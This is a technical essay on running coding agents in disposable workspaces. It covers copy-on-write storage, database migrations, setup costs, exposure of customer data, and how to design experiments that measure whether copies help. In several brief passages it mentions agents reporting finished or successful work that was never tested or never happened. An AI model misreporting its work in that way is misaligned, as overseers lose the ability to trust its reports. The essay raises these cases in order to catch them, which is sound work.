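The simplest way to avoid combining results badly is to keep only one. In Wang and Zheng's BranchFS, keeping one copy increases a counter on the original, which invalidates every other copy made from the same state, so an agent that finishes later can't add its changes. If an agent abandons its copy instead, the remaining copies stay valid.

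In the price example, the first agent's cache would go into the original, and the second agent's copy would become invalid. The second agent would have to start again from the new original, where it could see the cache and clear it after a bulk update. The rule avoids the conflict but requires some work to be repeated.

It suits the shop's two payment agents much better, because they are trying different libraries for the same job and the team wants only one. The first result to pass may not be the best, so Wang and Zheng's Python library also offers a mode that waits for every attempt and keeps the highest-scoring one. BranchFS covers only files, so the harness also has to discard the loser's database clone.

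### Recording what each agent read and wrote

Discarding a copy is wasteful if the two tasks are unrelated. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording everything that each agent reads and writes, called its state footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The harness can then run conflicting tasks in order and the rest in parallel.

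Git can't find these conflicts because it has no record of what an agent read. If the second agent in the price example looked at the update function to learn how the service stores prices, the footprints would be:

| | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Functions for looking up and updating a price | The same two functions, now with a cache |
| Second agent | Function for updating a price | A new function for bulk updates |

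The first agent changed a function that the second had relied on, so the harness would report a conflict even though the edits don't overlap.

Searches count as reads too. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that searches for uses of a definition, finds none and deletes it. Meanwhile, another agent sees the definition and adds code that uses it. Because the two edits are in different files, Git merges them without a conflict, and the resulting program is broken. A record of the search and of the second agent's read would reveal the problem.

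The researchers used four coding tasks to test how much such conflicts matter. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as planners and workers, and averaged the results over five runs. The most informative task was to remove an outdated argument from part of Django. One agent changed the central definition and three others updated the code that used it. The plan left out two dependencies. One agent's code still read an attribute that the first agent had deleted, and two agents wrote to the same test file.

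| How the agents worked | Time compared with one at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Same | Correct |
| In parallel, following the original plan | About 40% shorter | Wrong |
| In parallel, with conflicting tasks in order | About 19% shorter | Correct |

Neither parallel arrangement saved tokens. On the easiest task, agents that barely coordinated worked up to 2.4 times as fast and cost about 26 percent less, because the task description already contained the important dependencies and later agents repaired earlier mistakes. On the other two tasks, every plan was defective, regardless of how the agents carried it out.

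The corrected Django plan shows that parallel work can be both faster and correct once somebody knows the dependencies, but not that recording footprints would have found them in advance. The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planner and had it look for what it had missed. The 19 percent figure apparently excludes the time spent on the failed run.

Anyone building a working system would also have to decide how much detail it should record. If the system treats every file as one item, two agents that edit unrelated functions in the same file will seem to conflict. Mraz and colleagues leave this question open.

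### Keeping the payment upgrade

Suppose the first agent's code passes the tests in a clean copy and merges without a conflict. Its migration adds a required column to the payments table for the name of the provider that handled each payment, which it works out from the transaction number. The agent tested this on a clone of last night's backup, which had 800,000 rows.

The live table has since gained 1,500 rows. Twelve are gift-card payments, which the shop began accepting this morning and which have no transaction number. The code comparison shows nothing wrong, but the migration will fail on those 12 rows.

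Replacing the live database with the agent's clone would lose the 1,500 new payments. Neon can do this kind of replacement and keep the old version as a backup, but somebody would still have to copy the payments back from it.

According to Neon's *Move changes to production*, database branches that have diverged can't be merged automatically, because PostgreSQL has no built-in way to reconcile two changes to the same row.

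Netlify's *Data changes* describes a more selective tool from the web hosting company. It compares a branch with the live database, lists new and modified rows, and lets the user choose which to copy. All the chosen rows go in as one transaction, so a failure leaves the live database unchanged. This works for a small set of new records, but not for the shop:

- The tool won't copy rows into a table whose columns differ, and the migration adds a column.
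- It handles at most 50,000 rows, and the payments table alone has 801,500.
- The clone and the live database both number new payments from 800,001. If the agent made a test payment, the tool would list it as a modified version of a real customer's payment, and copying it would overwrite the real one.

The team should therefore keep the migration script and discard the cloned data. It makes a new backup, restores it to a fresh clone and runs the script there. When the script fails on the gift cards, the agent corrects it and the team repeats the test. Neon's *Schema diff* recommends comparing the structure of the two databases at this point to confirm that the script makes only the intended changes.

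The team then runs the script on the live database as a single transaction. If another unexpected payment has arrived in the meantime, PostgreSQL undoes the whole migration. Afterwards, the team checks that no payments are missing and that every row has a provider. The old code doesn't fill in the new column, so the team has to pause payments until the new code is running, or make the column optional at first.

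A second migration can cause trouble even if it changes a different table. *The migration graph*, by the database tool maker Prisma, explains that older tools run each migration once, in timestamp order. If another agent wrote its migration earlier but the team merges it later, the live database will already have run a migration with a later timestamp. The team should give the second migration a new timestamp and test it on a clone that includes the one merged first.

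Once the upgrade works, the team can delete both agents' containers, layers and database clones. It has to fetch any commits it wants first.

Deleting a workspace doesn't cancel the keys that were in it. A test key for the payment provider still works for anyone who has a copy, so the team has to cancel it on the provider's site. The team also has to cancel any passwords and access tokens it created for the agents.

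## What copies cost compared with working on the original

An agent that works in the original project folder needs no setup, because the packages, settings and database are already there. A copy needs all of these too, in some form. It also takes up disk space and memory until somebody deletes it, and any difference between the copy and the original can spoil the result.

### Storage

Suppose the web shop's team moves from two agents to eight. Eight plain copies of the 47 GB of files, packages and data take up 376 GB. With copy-on-write, the agents share one 47 GB base, and each stores only its own changes. If every agent changes 1 percent, or 0.47 GB, the total is about 51 GB:

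47 + 8 × 0.47 = 50.76 GB

The base contains a restored backup rather than the live database, so the original takes up another 47 GB either way.

Docker's *Storage drivers* documentation page gives the same formula for containers: the size of one shared image plus the sum of what each container has written. The formula excludes logs, mounted folders and volumes (storage that Docker keeps outside the container). It therefore excludes the shop's project folder and database, so Docker's size figures would leave out most of the 51 GB.

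The estimate also depends on agents changing only 1 percent, and an ordinary set-up script can raise that figure far higher. Cursor's *Worktrees* suggests scripts that run `npm ci`, a command that deletes any installed JavaScript packages and reinstalls them. This is harmless in a worktree, which starts without packages, but in a copy-on-write layer it replaces 5 GB of shared packages with 5 GB of private ones for every agent.

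| What the eight agents do | Total storage |
|---|---|
| Each changes 1 percent | 51 GB |
| Each also rewrites a 4 GB payments table | 83 GB |
| Each changes 1 percent and reinstalls the packages | 91 GB |
| Each edits a database kept in one 40 GB file, and the layer copies whole files | 368 GB |
| Each works in a plain copy | 376 GB |

*Sparse worktrees on a 6 GB repo*, by the developer vivecuervo7, describes three worktrees that shared installed packages and build results with the original. They appeared to take up 68 GB but used about 3.76 GB of disk. The first attempt, on Windows, had used 22 GB per worktree because the copy command made full copies without warning. A team can tell the two cases apart by checking how much free space the disk loses, since the folder sizes look the same.

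Virtual machines may share less data. According to Docker's *Architecture*, its virtual-machine sandboxes don't share images or layers. Eight sandboxes that each contain the shop's packages would therefore need 40 GB for the packages alone.

Separate container images take up a lot of storage when there are many tasks. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-MiniSandbox* that the containers for 500 bug-fixing tasks took up 605 GB, although the tasks came from only 12 projects. The team's lighter method, which stores only the project and its Python packages and uses the host machine for everything else, needed 89 GB.

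Saving snapshots adds further overhead. *DeltaBox* describes an option that skips the full snapshot after commands that only read files. Such commands accounted for 77 percent of the snapshots in one test, but after a rollback the system has to rerun the commands whose snapshots it skipped.

### Set-up time and cold caches

Most of the delay usually comes from getting packages onto the machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image wasn't on the machine yet. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with three large Python packages.

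Keeping the image on the machine avoids the download, but starting the container can still be slow. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 bug-fixing runs, excluding downloads, and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time. This was mainly because Podman, the container program, had to change the recorded owner of the files in each image, which takes longer for larger images. Other container set-ups may not need this step.

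Lighter methods of preparing a workspace can save a lot of time. Yuan and colleagues needed about 89 seconds to prepare a container and about 24 seconds with their own method, in runs that lasted four to six minutes. The faster preparation didn't noticeably harm the results, since models trained in the two kinds of workspace scored within 1 percentage point of each other. On vivecuervo7's project, a full worktree with freshly installed packages took about 50 seconds to set up, while a partial one that shared the original's packages took about 4 seconds.

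Nobody can prepare an image with every package an agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions, and in 30.8 percent of them the agent used new packages after its first turn. One agent classified product reviews, then plotted them, then sorted them by topic, and each new step needed packages that the previous one hadn't.

A fresh copy may also lack a build cache, which stores compiled code for the next build to reuse. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system where several agents repair security flaws, reports that a build cache reduced build time by 55 percent across 107 C projects. A build without the cache therefore takes about 2.2 times as long. For Java projects, sharing downloaded packages saved 66 percent.

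One shortcut is to link the copy to the original's packages or build results. Cursor advises against linking packages because it can cause problems in the main folder. If an agent upgrades the payment library through such a link, it upgrades the library in the original too. A copy-on-write clone of the same folder is nearly as fast and avoids this.

### Memory, ports and idle machines

Memory usually runs out before processing power. In the runs Zheng and colleagues measured, the agent used about 185 MB while it waited for the model, and its average processor load was below 14 percent of one core. But tests and installations raised memory use to as much as 4 GB in some tasks, for a second or two at a time. Eight agents would need about 1.5 GB while waiting and up to 32 GB if all their peaks coincided. The shop's databases and test servers also need memory.

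A system for more general tasks needed much less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports a peak of about 200 MB per container, so 512 containers used 5 percent of a large server's memory. A team should therefore measure how much memory its own tests use rather than rely on a published figure.

Another drawback of copies is that tight resource limits lower the completion rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Eight agents sharing one laptop may therefore each do worse than a single agent running alone on it. The developers of Terminal-Bench later set better limits by running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that no longer affected the scores. The shop's team can do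 the same with one typical task.

Agents in worktrees also compete for network ports. In *How to work with worktrees?*, a question on Cursor's forum, the user Ingvar complains that agents in separate worktrees all try to use a test server on port 3000. If the second server fails to start, the second agent's tests may run against the first agent's server and so test the wrong code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends giving each worktree its own settings file, test database and range of ports.

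Rented machines also cost money while idle. If eight agents finish at 6 p.m. and a reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., the eight machines sit unused for a combined 120 hours, which costs $24 a night at $0.20 an hour. Saving each machine's state and switching it off avoids most of this expense, but somebody has to build or buy a system that can restore the machines reliably.

### Upkeep and clean-up

Set-up scripts need maintenance as the project changes. The script that vivecuervo7 wrote for the project's web pages is a couple of hundred lines long, and the one for its server code is several times longer and works only for that project. The worktrees saved time on three reviewed code changes, which three agents finished in 7.5 minutes working side by side, compared with an estimated 18 minutes one after another. But after a few weeks, vivecuervo7 used the method only for particular jobs and advised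 against it for projects of ordinary size.

Abandoned copies can quickly take up a lot of disk space. In *Windows: Request to disable automatic worktree creation*, a Cursor user with a 2 GB project reports that more than 20 worktrees built up within a week and used about 140 GB. Cursor's staff replied that the automatic clean-up might have failed.

Deleting copies too soon is worse, because it can destroy unfinished work. In another forum thread, *Cursor removes active worktree directories and then closes/crashes unexpectedly*, a user complains of losing two worktrees after hours of work. Cursor now keeps up to 25 worktrees per machine by default and deletes the oldest beyond that, including ones that a user made directly with Git.

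Other products have safeguards against losing work. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, the Codex app saves a snapshot before it deletes a worktree, so the user can restore the work. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* says that Claude Code's periodic clean-up keeps any worktree with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits. Somebody then has to go through the remaining folders by hand.

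More copies also mean more results to review. If a developer needs 20 minutes to judge each version of the payment upgrade, choosing among eight takes 2 hours and 40 minutes.

### When work in a copy fails on the original

An agent's work can pass every test in the copy and still fail when the team applies it. Old data was the reason in the case of the gift-card payments, and other differences can have the same effect:

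| Difference | What could go wrong in the web shop |
|---|---|
| Missing secrets | The agent has no password for the shipping company's service, so it guesses the format of the replies |
| Other software versions | The migration uses the function `uuidv7()`, which exists in PostgreSQL 18, but the live server runs version 16 |
| Absent services | The stand-in for the fraud check answers at once, while the real one sometimes takes longer than the new checkout page will wait |
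| Less data | The migration is fast on a small sample and blocks the live payments table for hours |

A migration that runs quickly on a sample can take much longer on the full table. Suppose it takes 2 seconds on a sample of 8,000 payments, and the full table has about 800,000, or 100 times as many. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, the live migration takes 200 seconds. If the script compares every payment with every other, it takes 10,000 times as long as on the sample, which is more than five hours.

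A copy can also make the agent's work worse without causing an error. Ma describes this problem in *What we've learned building cloud agents*, about Cursor's agents, which run on their own virtual machines. An agent on a developer's laptop already has a working set of tools, but Cursor has to rebuild everything for the cloud. When something was missing, the only sign was often "a subtle degradation in output quality", which people could easily blame on the model.

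For example, if the shop's workspace lacks the browser that the checkout tests need, the agent can still edit the code, read through it and report that it has finished. The harness records a normal run, although nobody has tested the checkout.

Ma calls a complete environment the most important factor in the quality of cloud agents' work, but gives no measurements, and Cursor sells these agents. In *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, Hogan and Saripalli describe preparing the company's own code for agents. Most of its developers use Macs, so the team had to adapt many scripts to the Linux cloud machines. Written instructions helped agents only a little because the commands were complicated. Agents ran the code reliably once the team had built a single program that starts every service.

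Cloud agents' share of the code changes merged into Cursor's main project has since risen from about one in ten to more than half. Models also improved during those months, so the better environment can't explain the whole increase.

The developer's trial run before the agents start will catch many of these gaps. The team should also require the agent to list every test it couldn't run, so that a successful run with untested code at least looks different from one in which every test passed.

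### Personal data in copies

Cloning the shop's database for eight agents gives all eight access to every customer's name, address and order history. Copy-on-write reduces the disk space the clones use, but it doesn't reduce this exposure, since each agent can still read every row.

The data can also leave the workspace during normal work. The output of every command goes to the model, so an agent that prints 50 rows of the customer table sends those customers' details to the company that runs the model. An allowlist can't prevent this, because the agent must be able to reach the model.

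Copies also make personal data harder to delete. If a customer asks the shop to erase their records, as European law often entitles them to, the team has to remove the records from every clone and snapshot as well as the original.

Masking lowers these risks by replacing names, addresses and similar details with invented ones before the agent gets the data. But it can also remove details the task needs. The shop's migration relies on the transaction numbers, so if the masking program replaces them with random digits, the agent can't test the migration. If the program keeps them, anyone with access to the provider's records can look up who paid.

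Masked data also tends to be too tidy. It may contain no invented names with apostrophes or invented addresses without postcodes, so bugs triggered by either stay hidden. Masking can also miss personal details, such as a phone number that a customer typed into the delivery instructions.

Synthetic data contains no real customer records because a program generates every row, usually from rules someone wrote. This makes it safer to share, but it contains only the kinds of cases the rule writer thought of. For example, rules written last week would not have produced a gift-card payment without a transaction number.

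A sensible compromise is to let the agents develop the migration on masked data and have a person test the finished script on an unmasked backup that the agents can't read. If the test fails, the person should remove any customer details from the error messages before passing them to the agents, because PostgreSQL's error messages can include the whole row that caused the problem.

### When set-up pays for itself

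Suppose it takes the team 40 hours to repair the damage when an agent ruins the original, and three minutes to set up a copy for each run. If the copy prevents that damage, it saves time on average when:

chance of damage per run × 40 hours > 3 minutes

If damage to the original would set work back by forty hours and a copy takes three minutes to set up, copying saves time on average when damage would otherwise occur more often than once in 800 runs. With a ten-second set-up, the threshold drops to once in 14,400 runs, so a copy is worthwhile even if the agent is very reliable.

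A set-up time of ten seconds is realistic if somebody has prepared the workspace in advance. In a log from *Environment Error when running Cloud Agent*, a thread by the Cursor user Bobby_Lansing, a cloud machine restored a prepared 2.85 GB environment in 5 seconds. But occasional failures can account for most of the average set-up time. In *Security Reviewer Cloud Agent*, another user reports an agent that had been stuck in set-up for 41 minutes. One such delay in 100 runs would add about 25 seconds to the average.

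Upkeep can matter even more once set-up is fast. If a developer spends four hours a month on the set-up scripts and the team starts 200 runs a month, that adds 72 seconds per run:

| Assumption | The copy saves time if damage would occur more often than |
|---|---|
| Three-minute set-up | Once in 800 runs |
| Three-minute set-up, and the copy prevents only half of the damage | Once in 400 runs |
| Ten-second set-up | Once in 14,400 runs |
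| Ten-second set-up plus 72 seconds of upkeep | Once in about 1,760 runs |

The calculation counts a minute of the agent's waiting the same as a minute of a developer's repair work. If the developer does something else while the workspace starts, the set-up time should count for less than it does in the table, and the copy becomes worthwhile sooner.

The chance of damage is the hardest number to find, and a team's own record is of limited help. If the true rate were one in 800 runs, the team would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no damage in its first 800. It would need about 2,400 runs without damage to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 800.

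The break-even calculation doesn't cover some losses. If an agent deletes today's orders and no backup includes them, 40 hours of work won't bring them back. Repair time also doesn't measure the harm to customers who have paid and receive nothing. The team should therefore use the calculation only for damage that it can repair and that affects nobody else. When irreplaceable data or customers' money is at risk, making a copy is worth the three minutes even if the team expects never to need it.

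## Testing whether disposable workspaces help

The break-even calculation covers only damage. A team may also want to know whether its agents finish more tasks in disposable workspaces. Published studies are a poor guide to this because they use different tasks and usually change several things at once. The web shop's team can measure the effect on its own agents if it has enough tasks.

### Four changes to keep apart

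Suppose a team moves its agents from the project folder into containers, where they work on copies. At the same time, it turns off approval requests, adds a rollback tool and allows three attempts per task, which uses more computation. If the completion rate then rises from 60 to 75 percent, any of these changes could have caused the rise, and the containers may have contributed nothing.

To separate the causes, the team needs conditions that differ in one respect at a time. The "original" in this test is a stand-in set of the shop's files, data and services that no customer uses, so an agent can wreck it safely.

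| Condition | Agent works on | Action | After a failed attempt | Compare with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The stand-in | Restricted | Stops | | |
| Copy | A copy | Restricted | Stops | Direct | Working on a copy |
| Free | A copy | Free | Stops | Copy | Freedom to act |
| Retry | A copy | Restricted | Starts over | Copy | Extra computation |
| Rollback | A copy | Restricted | Returns to a snapshot | Retry | Returning to a midpoint instead of the start |
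| Free with rollback | A copy | Free | Returns to a snapshot | Copy, Free and Rollback | Whether freedom and rollback reinforce each other |

For the last comparison, suppose the completion rate is 70 percent in Copy, 73 in Free, 72 in Rollback and 79 with both. Freedom alone adds 3 points and rollback alone adds 2, so the other 4 points of the 9-point gain come from combining them.

Every run gets the same model, harness, task description and token cap, as in Graviet and Shah's comparison of retries and branching. The cap has to include any tokens a second model uses to review the work or choose a snapshot. The test needs the Retry condition because an agent that can roll back keeps using tokens after a failure, while one that stops after its first failure leaves part of its cap unused. The agents in Retry and Rollback should use the same visible tests to decide that an attempt has failed,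 and none should see the verifier's result.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends including such a cheap alternative in every comparison and cites a re-evaluation in which simply retrying the model could match more elaborate agent designs on short programming exercises at a fraction of the cost.

The team should also log how often agents roll back. If they roll back in 2 percent of runs, the rollbacks themselves can't explain a 5-point gain in task completion, though knowing they could roll back might have changed how the agents worked.

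A test of restricted action is hard to repeat exactly when people answer the approval requests, and nobody would read thousands of them carefully. A program can answer instead, approving the commands that a known solution needs and refusing the rest. It waits as long as the team's developers usually take to answer. The task's time limit keeps running during the wait, because slow answers can make the agent fail a task by running out of time. The program doesn't reproduce the mistakes people make when approving requests, so the team still needs a smaller sample with real people.

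Running all six conditions is expensive. A small team can start with Direct, which is roughly its current setup, and "Free with rollback", which is roughly what it might adopt. If their results hardly differ, the team can test the other four later.

### Building the stand-in

The team rebuilds the stand-in from a stored image before every run, with masked data, a test payment account and a fake mail server. Each condition must start from the same state. Jarmak found that one of their own designs failed to do this. One group of agents got a transformed version of the code and the other got the original, so the supposedly matched tasks were different. The team should keep differences that copying itself causes, such as missing packages in a worktree, because they are part of what it wants to measure.

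Nothing should carry over from one run to the next. LatticeFlow's *session isolation claude managed agent* describes a suitable check. One session writes a file containing a marker, and the check fails if any successful tool result in the next session contains that marker.

Microsoft (2026) warns that user names, workspace paths and folder names can skew an agent's behaviour. If the agents work in `/live-shop` in one condition and `/throwaway-copy` in another, the names may cause part of any difference in results. The path and the prompt's description of the workspace should therefore be the same in both conditions.

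Memory and processor limits need the same care, especially if snapshots leave less memory for the agent's tests. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic recorded infrastructure errors in 5.8 percent of runs under strict limits and 2.1 percent when agents could use three times the specified resources. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. The team should therefore run tests from all conditions in random order over several days.

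Before each run, a short program should confirm that the condition is in force. Davidovich and colleagues checked that forbidden operations and attempts to bypass the limits failed, and that permitted operations still worked. They discarded and repeated runs in which the set-up malfunctioned, but never repeated a run that already had a score.

That rule suits a benchmark, but it can favour copies in this test. If 4 percent of copies fail to start and the team repeats those runs, the results leave out failures that copying caused. The team should report the number of discarded runs for each condition and calculate the completion rate again, counting those runs as failures.

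### What to measure

To measure **completion rate**, the verifier checks the stand-in and ignores what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that might say it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If the agent works on a copy, a program first applies the result to the stand-in by a fixed rule, such as applying it if the visible tests pass. Checking only the copy would miss cases where the work succeeds there but fails on the original.

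**Cost per completed task** is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of completed tasks. If 100 Direct runs cost $200 and complete 70 tasks, the figure is $2.86. If 100 Rollback runs cost $260 and complete 75, it is $3.47. The five additional tasks cost $12 each, which is cheap if a developer would otherwise spend an hour on each.

**Human minutes** include time spent answering requests, reviewing results, repairing damage and maintaining the set-up scripts. Counting only approval requests would favour letting the agent act freely, since a developer who answers fewer requests may spend longer on review.

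**Unintended changes.** The team can find these by comparing the stand-in before and after the run:

1. Before the run, a program records the path, permissions and hash of every file, and a hash of every database row under its identifying number.
2. After the run, and after applying any result from a copy, the program records them again and lists the differences.
3. It removes the changes that also appear on a stand-in left idle for the same time, such as new log entries.
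4. It removes the changes that the task requires, and a person judges the rest.

The team should make a separate list for each copy before deleting it, to see how much damage the copy took in place of the original. The Direct runs also give a first estimate of the chance of damage per run, which the break-even calculation lacks.

**Outside effects.** A recording service replaces the payment provider and the mail server, and logs requests and their effects. In UndoBench's paired runs, Sah and colleagues separated the requests an agent sent from the changes the service made. If an agent sends the same payment twice with an idempotency key, the recorder should show two requests and one charge. It should also report missing effects, such as a required receipt that the agent never sent.

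### Checking the tasks first

Every task needs a passing reference solution in every condition. As in Boundary-Bench's audit, a developer may have to write a different solution where the limits block the usual one. In the Copy condition, the check must include applying the result to the stand-in. In Rollback, the developer should complete half of the solution, save a snapshot, break something, restore the snapshot and finish. If a task is impossible in one condition, the team should report it separately and leave it out of the main comparison in all conditions.

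The verifier also needs testing. It should pass the reference solution and fail both the untouched stand-in and a version with a known mistake. Anthropic notes that when a capable model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It also describes a verifier that was too narrow, which failed Claude Opus 4.5 for finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

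Such defects are common even in well-known benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found them in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking. A comparison of workspaces may be less robust to defects, because a defect can affect only one condition, as the SQLite check in Boundary-Bench did.

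Davidovich and colleagues had a sensible rule for repairing verifiers. A repair could make a verifier accept more valid solutions but couldn't remove any substantive requirement, and they applied each repaired verifier to every condition. They also kept the original results so readers could see what each repair had changed.

### How many runs

The same agent set-up rarely gets the same score twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Scores varied even when they set the models to choose words without randomness.

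In one such pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

The team should therefore decide in advance what size of improvement would change its decision. Suppose that is a rise from 70 to 75 percent. The usual standards are a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is called 80 percent power. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of independent runs per condition, each on a different task:

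n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The middle part measures how much single results vary in the two conditions, and the last number is the difference that the team wants to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, small improvements need far more runs:

| Rise in completion rate | Runs per condition |
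|---|---|
| 70% to 72% | about 8,100 |
| 70% to 75% | about 1,250 |
| 70% to 80% | about 290 |
| 70% to 90% | about 60 |

Running each scenario at least five times, as Microsoft advises, helps expose freak results, but a comparison of only a few scenarios will still be too imprecise to detect a 5-point gain.

Testing free action and rollback in one experiment takes fewer runs than testing them separately, because every run counts toward both comparisons. With 625 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the team can compare 1,250 runs with free action to 1,250 with restricted action, and 1,250 runs with rollback to 1,250 without. The team would need about 2,500 runs per condition, four times as many, to detect whether rollback raises task completion by 5 percentage points more when the agent can act freely than when it is restricted.

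### Pairing by task

The team can roughly halve the number of runs by giving both conditions the same tasks. Some tasks are easy in either condition and some are hard in both, so comparing the results task by task removes much of the variation in difficulty. What matters then is how often the two conditions give different results on the same task:

| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect a rise from 70% to 75% |
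|---|---|
| 40%, as if the results were unrelated | about 1,250 |
| 21% | about 650 |
| 11% | about 340 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that matches the middle row. Each task needs a run in both conditions, so 650 tasks take 1,300 runs instead of 2,500. At $2 a run, the test costs $2,600 instead of $5,000.

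Suppose the agent completes 84 of the 650 tasks only in the Copy condition and 52 only in the Direct condition, with the same result in both conditions on the other 514. For such results, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the 136 tasks on which the results differ. If neither condition were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in 1,000.

The plan can also fail for reasons that no formula covers, such as a hidden difference between two machines. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares a system with itself. The shop's team can do the same by running the Copy condition twice under different labels. A clear difference between the two sets of results would point to a fault in the experiment.

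Copying by itself may well have no effect on completion, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there is no effect. With 650 paired tasks and a measured difference of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extends about 3.5 percentage points either side of zero. The team could rule out an effect of 5 points, but not one of 3. Before it sees the results, the team should choose the largest difference it would ignore.

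### Repeating five tasks does not make many tasks

A team with only five good tasks might run each one 250 times to reach 1,250 runs. This would give very precise results for those five tasks but little information about any others. Repeating a task averages out the differences between its runs, but not the luck involved in choosing the tasks.

Suppose an agent's chance of success on a new task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. By Miller's formulas, the standard error of the agent's score, a measure of its typical error, is 1.4 points if 1,250 runs are each on a different task, but 13 points if the same number of runs is split evenly among five tasks.

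The effect of a workspace also varies between tasks. A copy might help with database migrations but hinder jobs that need installed packages, and five tasks are too few to show how common each kind is. Graviet and Shah make the same point about their five tasks, and say that any generalisation should be from tasks rather than runs.

Jarmak gives a real example with five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. One set-up led another by 0.054 on average, and the whole lead came from one task, on which it led by 0.300. After three runs of every task in each set-up, the average lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task fell to zero. Jarmak averaged each task's three runs before the analysis, so the test still had five paired observations rather than 15.

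In UndoBench, idempotency keys raised recovery by 10.7 points. If the 802 runs per method in that comparison had been independent, the 95 percent interval would have been roughly 6 to 16 points. Sah and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks and, with only 12 of them, got an interval of 0 to 24 points. Tasks from the same part of a project can also resemble each other, in which case the team should group them in the same way. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports both paired and grouped comparisons.

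Published advice on how many times to repeat a test can mislead here. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the full 500-task benchmark per agent, or 4,500 attempts, but their calculation covers only the variation between runs on those tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs each pairing it compares 52 times on one coding task, which shows how much results vary on that task but not how they would vary on others.

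Few teams have 650 tasks. They can make some from past code changes, but each needs a verifier and a reference solution. With 30 paired tasks and one run per condition, the smallest gain a team could reliably detect is about 23 points. If a third of the variation comes from the choice of tasks, five runs per condition would lower that to about 16 points, and no number of runs would lower it below about 13. Thirty tasks are enough to notice a very large improvement or a broken set-up, but a team that wants to detect a 5-point gain should collect more tasks before adding more runs.

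### Misleading results

| Misleading result | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The team counts more attempts as better isolation | Agents in copies used more tokens, or the team kept the best of several results | Compare with retries under the same token cap |
| The team counts fewer prompts as more completed work | Approval requests fell, but nobody checked the final state | Use the completion rate as the main outcome |
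| Looser limits look like a benefit of copying | Only the agents in copies had administrator rights or extra memory | Change the limits in a separate condition |
| Rollback looks harmful because agents use it on hard tasks | The analysis compares runs that rolled back with runs that didn't | Compare all runs by the condition the team assigned |
| A faulty verifier looks like a weak agent | One task never passes in one condition | Run the reference solution there and repair the verifier for all conditions |
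| Repeated runs hide failures to start | One condition has many more discarded runs | Recalculate with those runs as failures |
| A clean stand-in looks like proof of safety | File hashes match, but the recorder lists emails or charges | Report outside effects separately |
| Many runs look like broad evidence | The confidence interval is narrow although the test had only five tasks | Calculate the interval by task and add tasks |
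| A small test seems to show that copying has no effect | The interval includes gains or losses that would matter | Add tasks, or report the result as inconclusive |
| One lucky comparison becomes the headline | The team tried many outcomes and reports only the best | Choose the main outcome in advance and repeat the test on new tasks |
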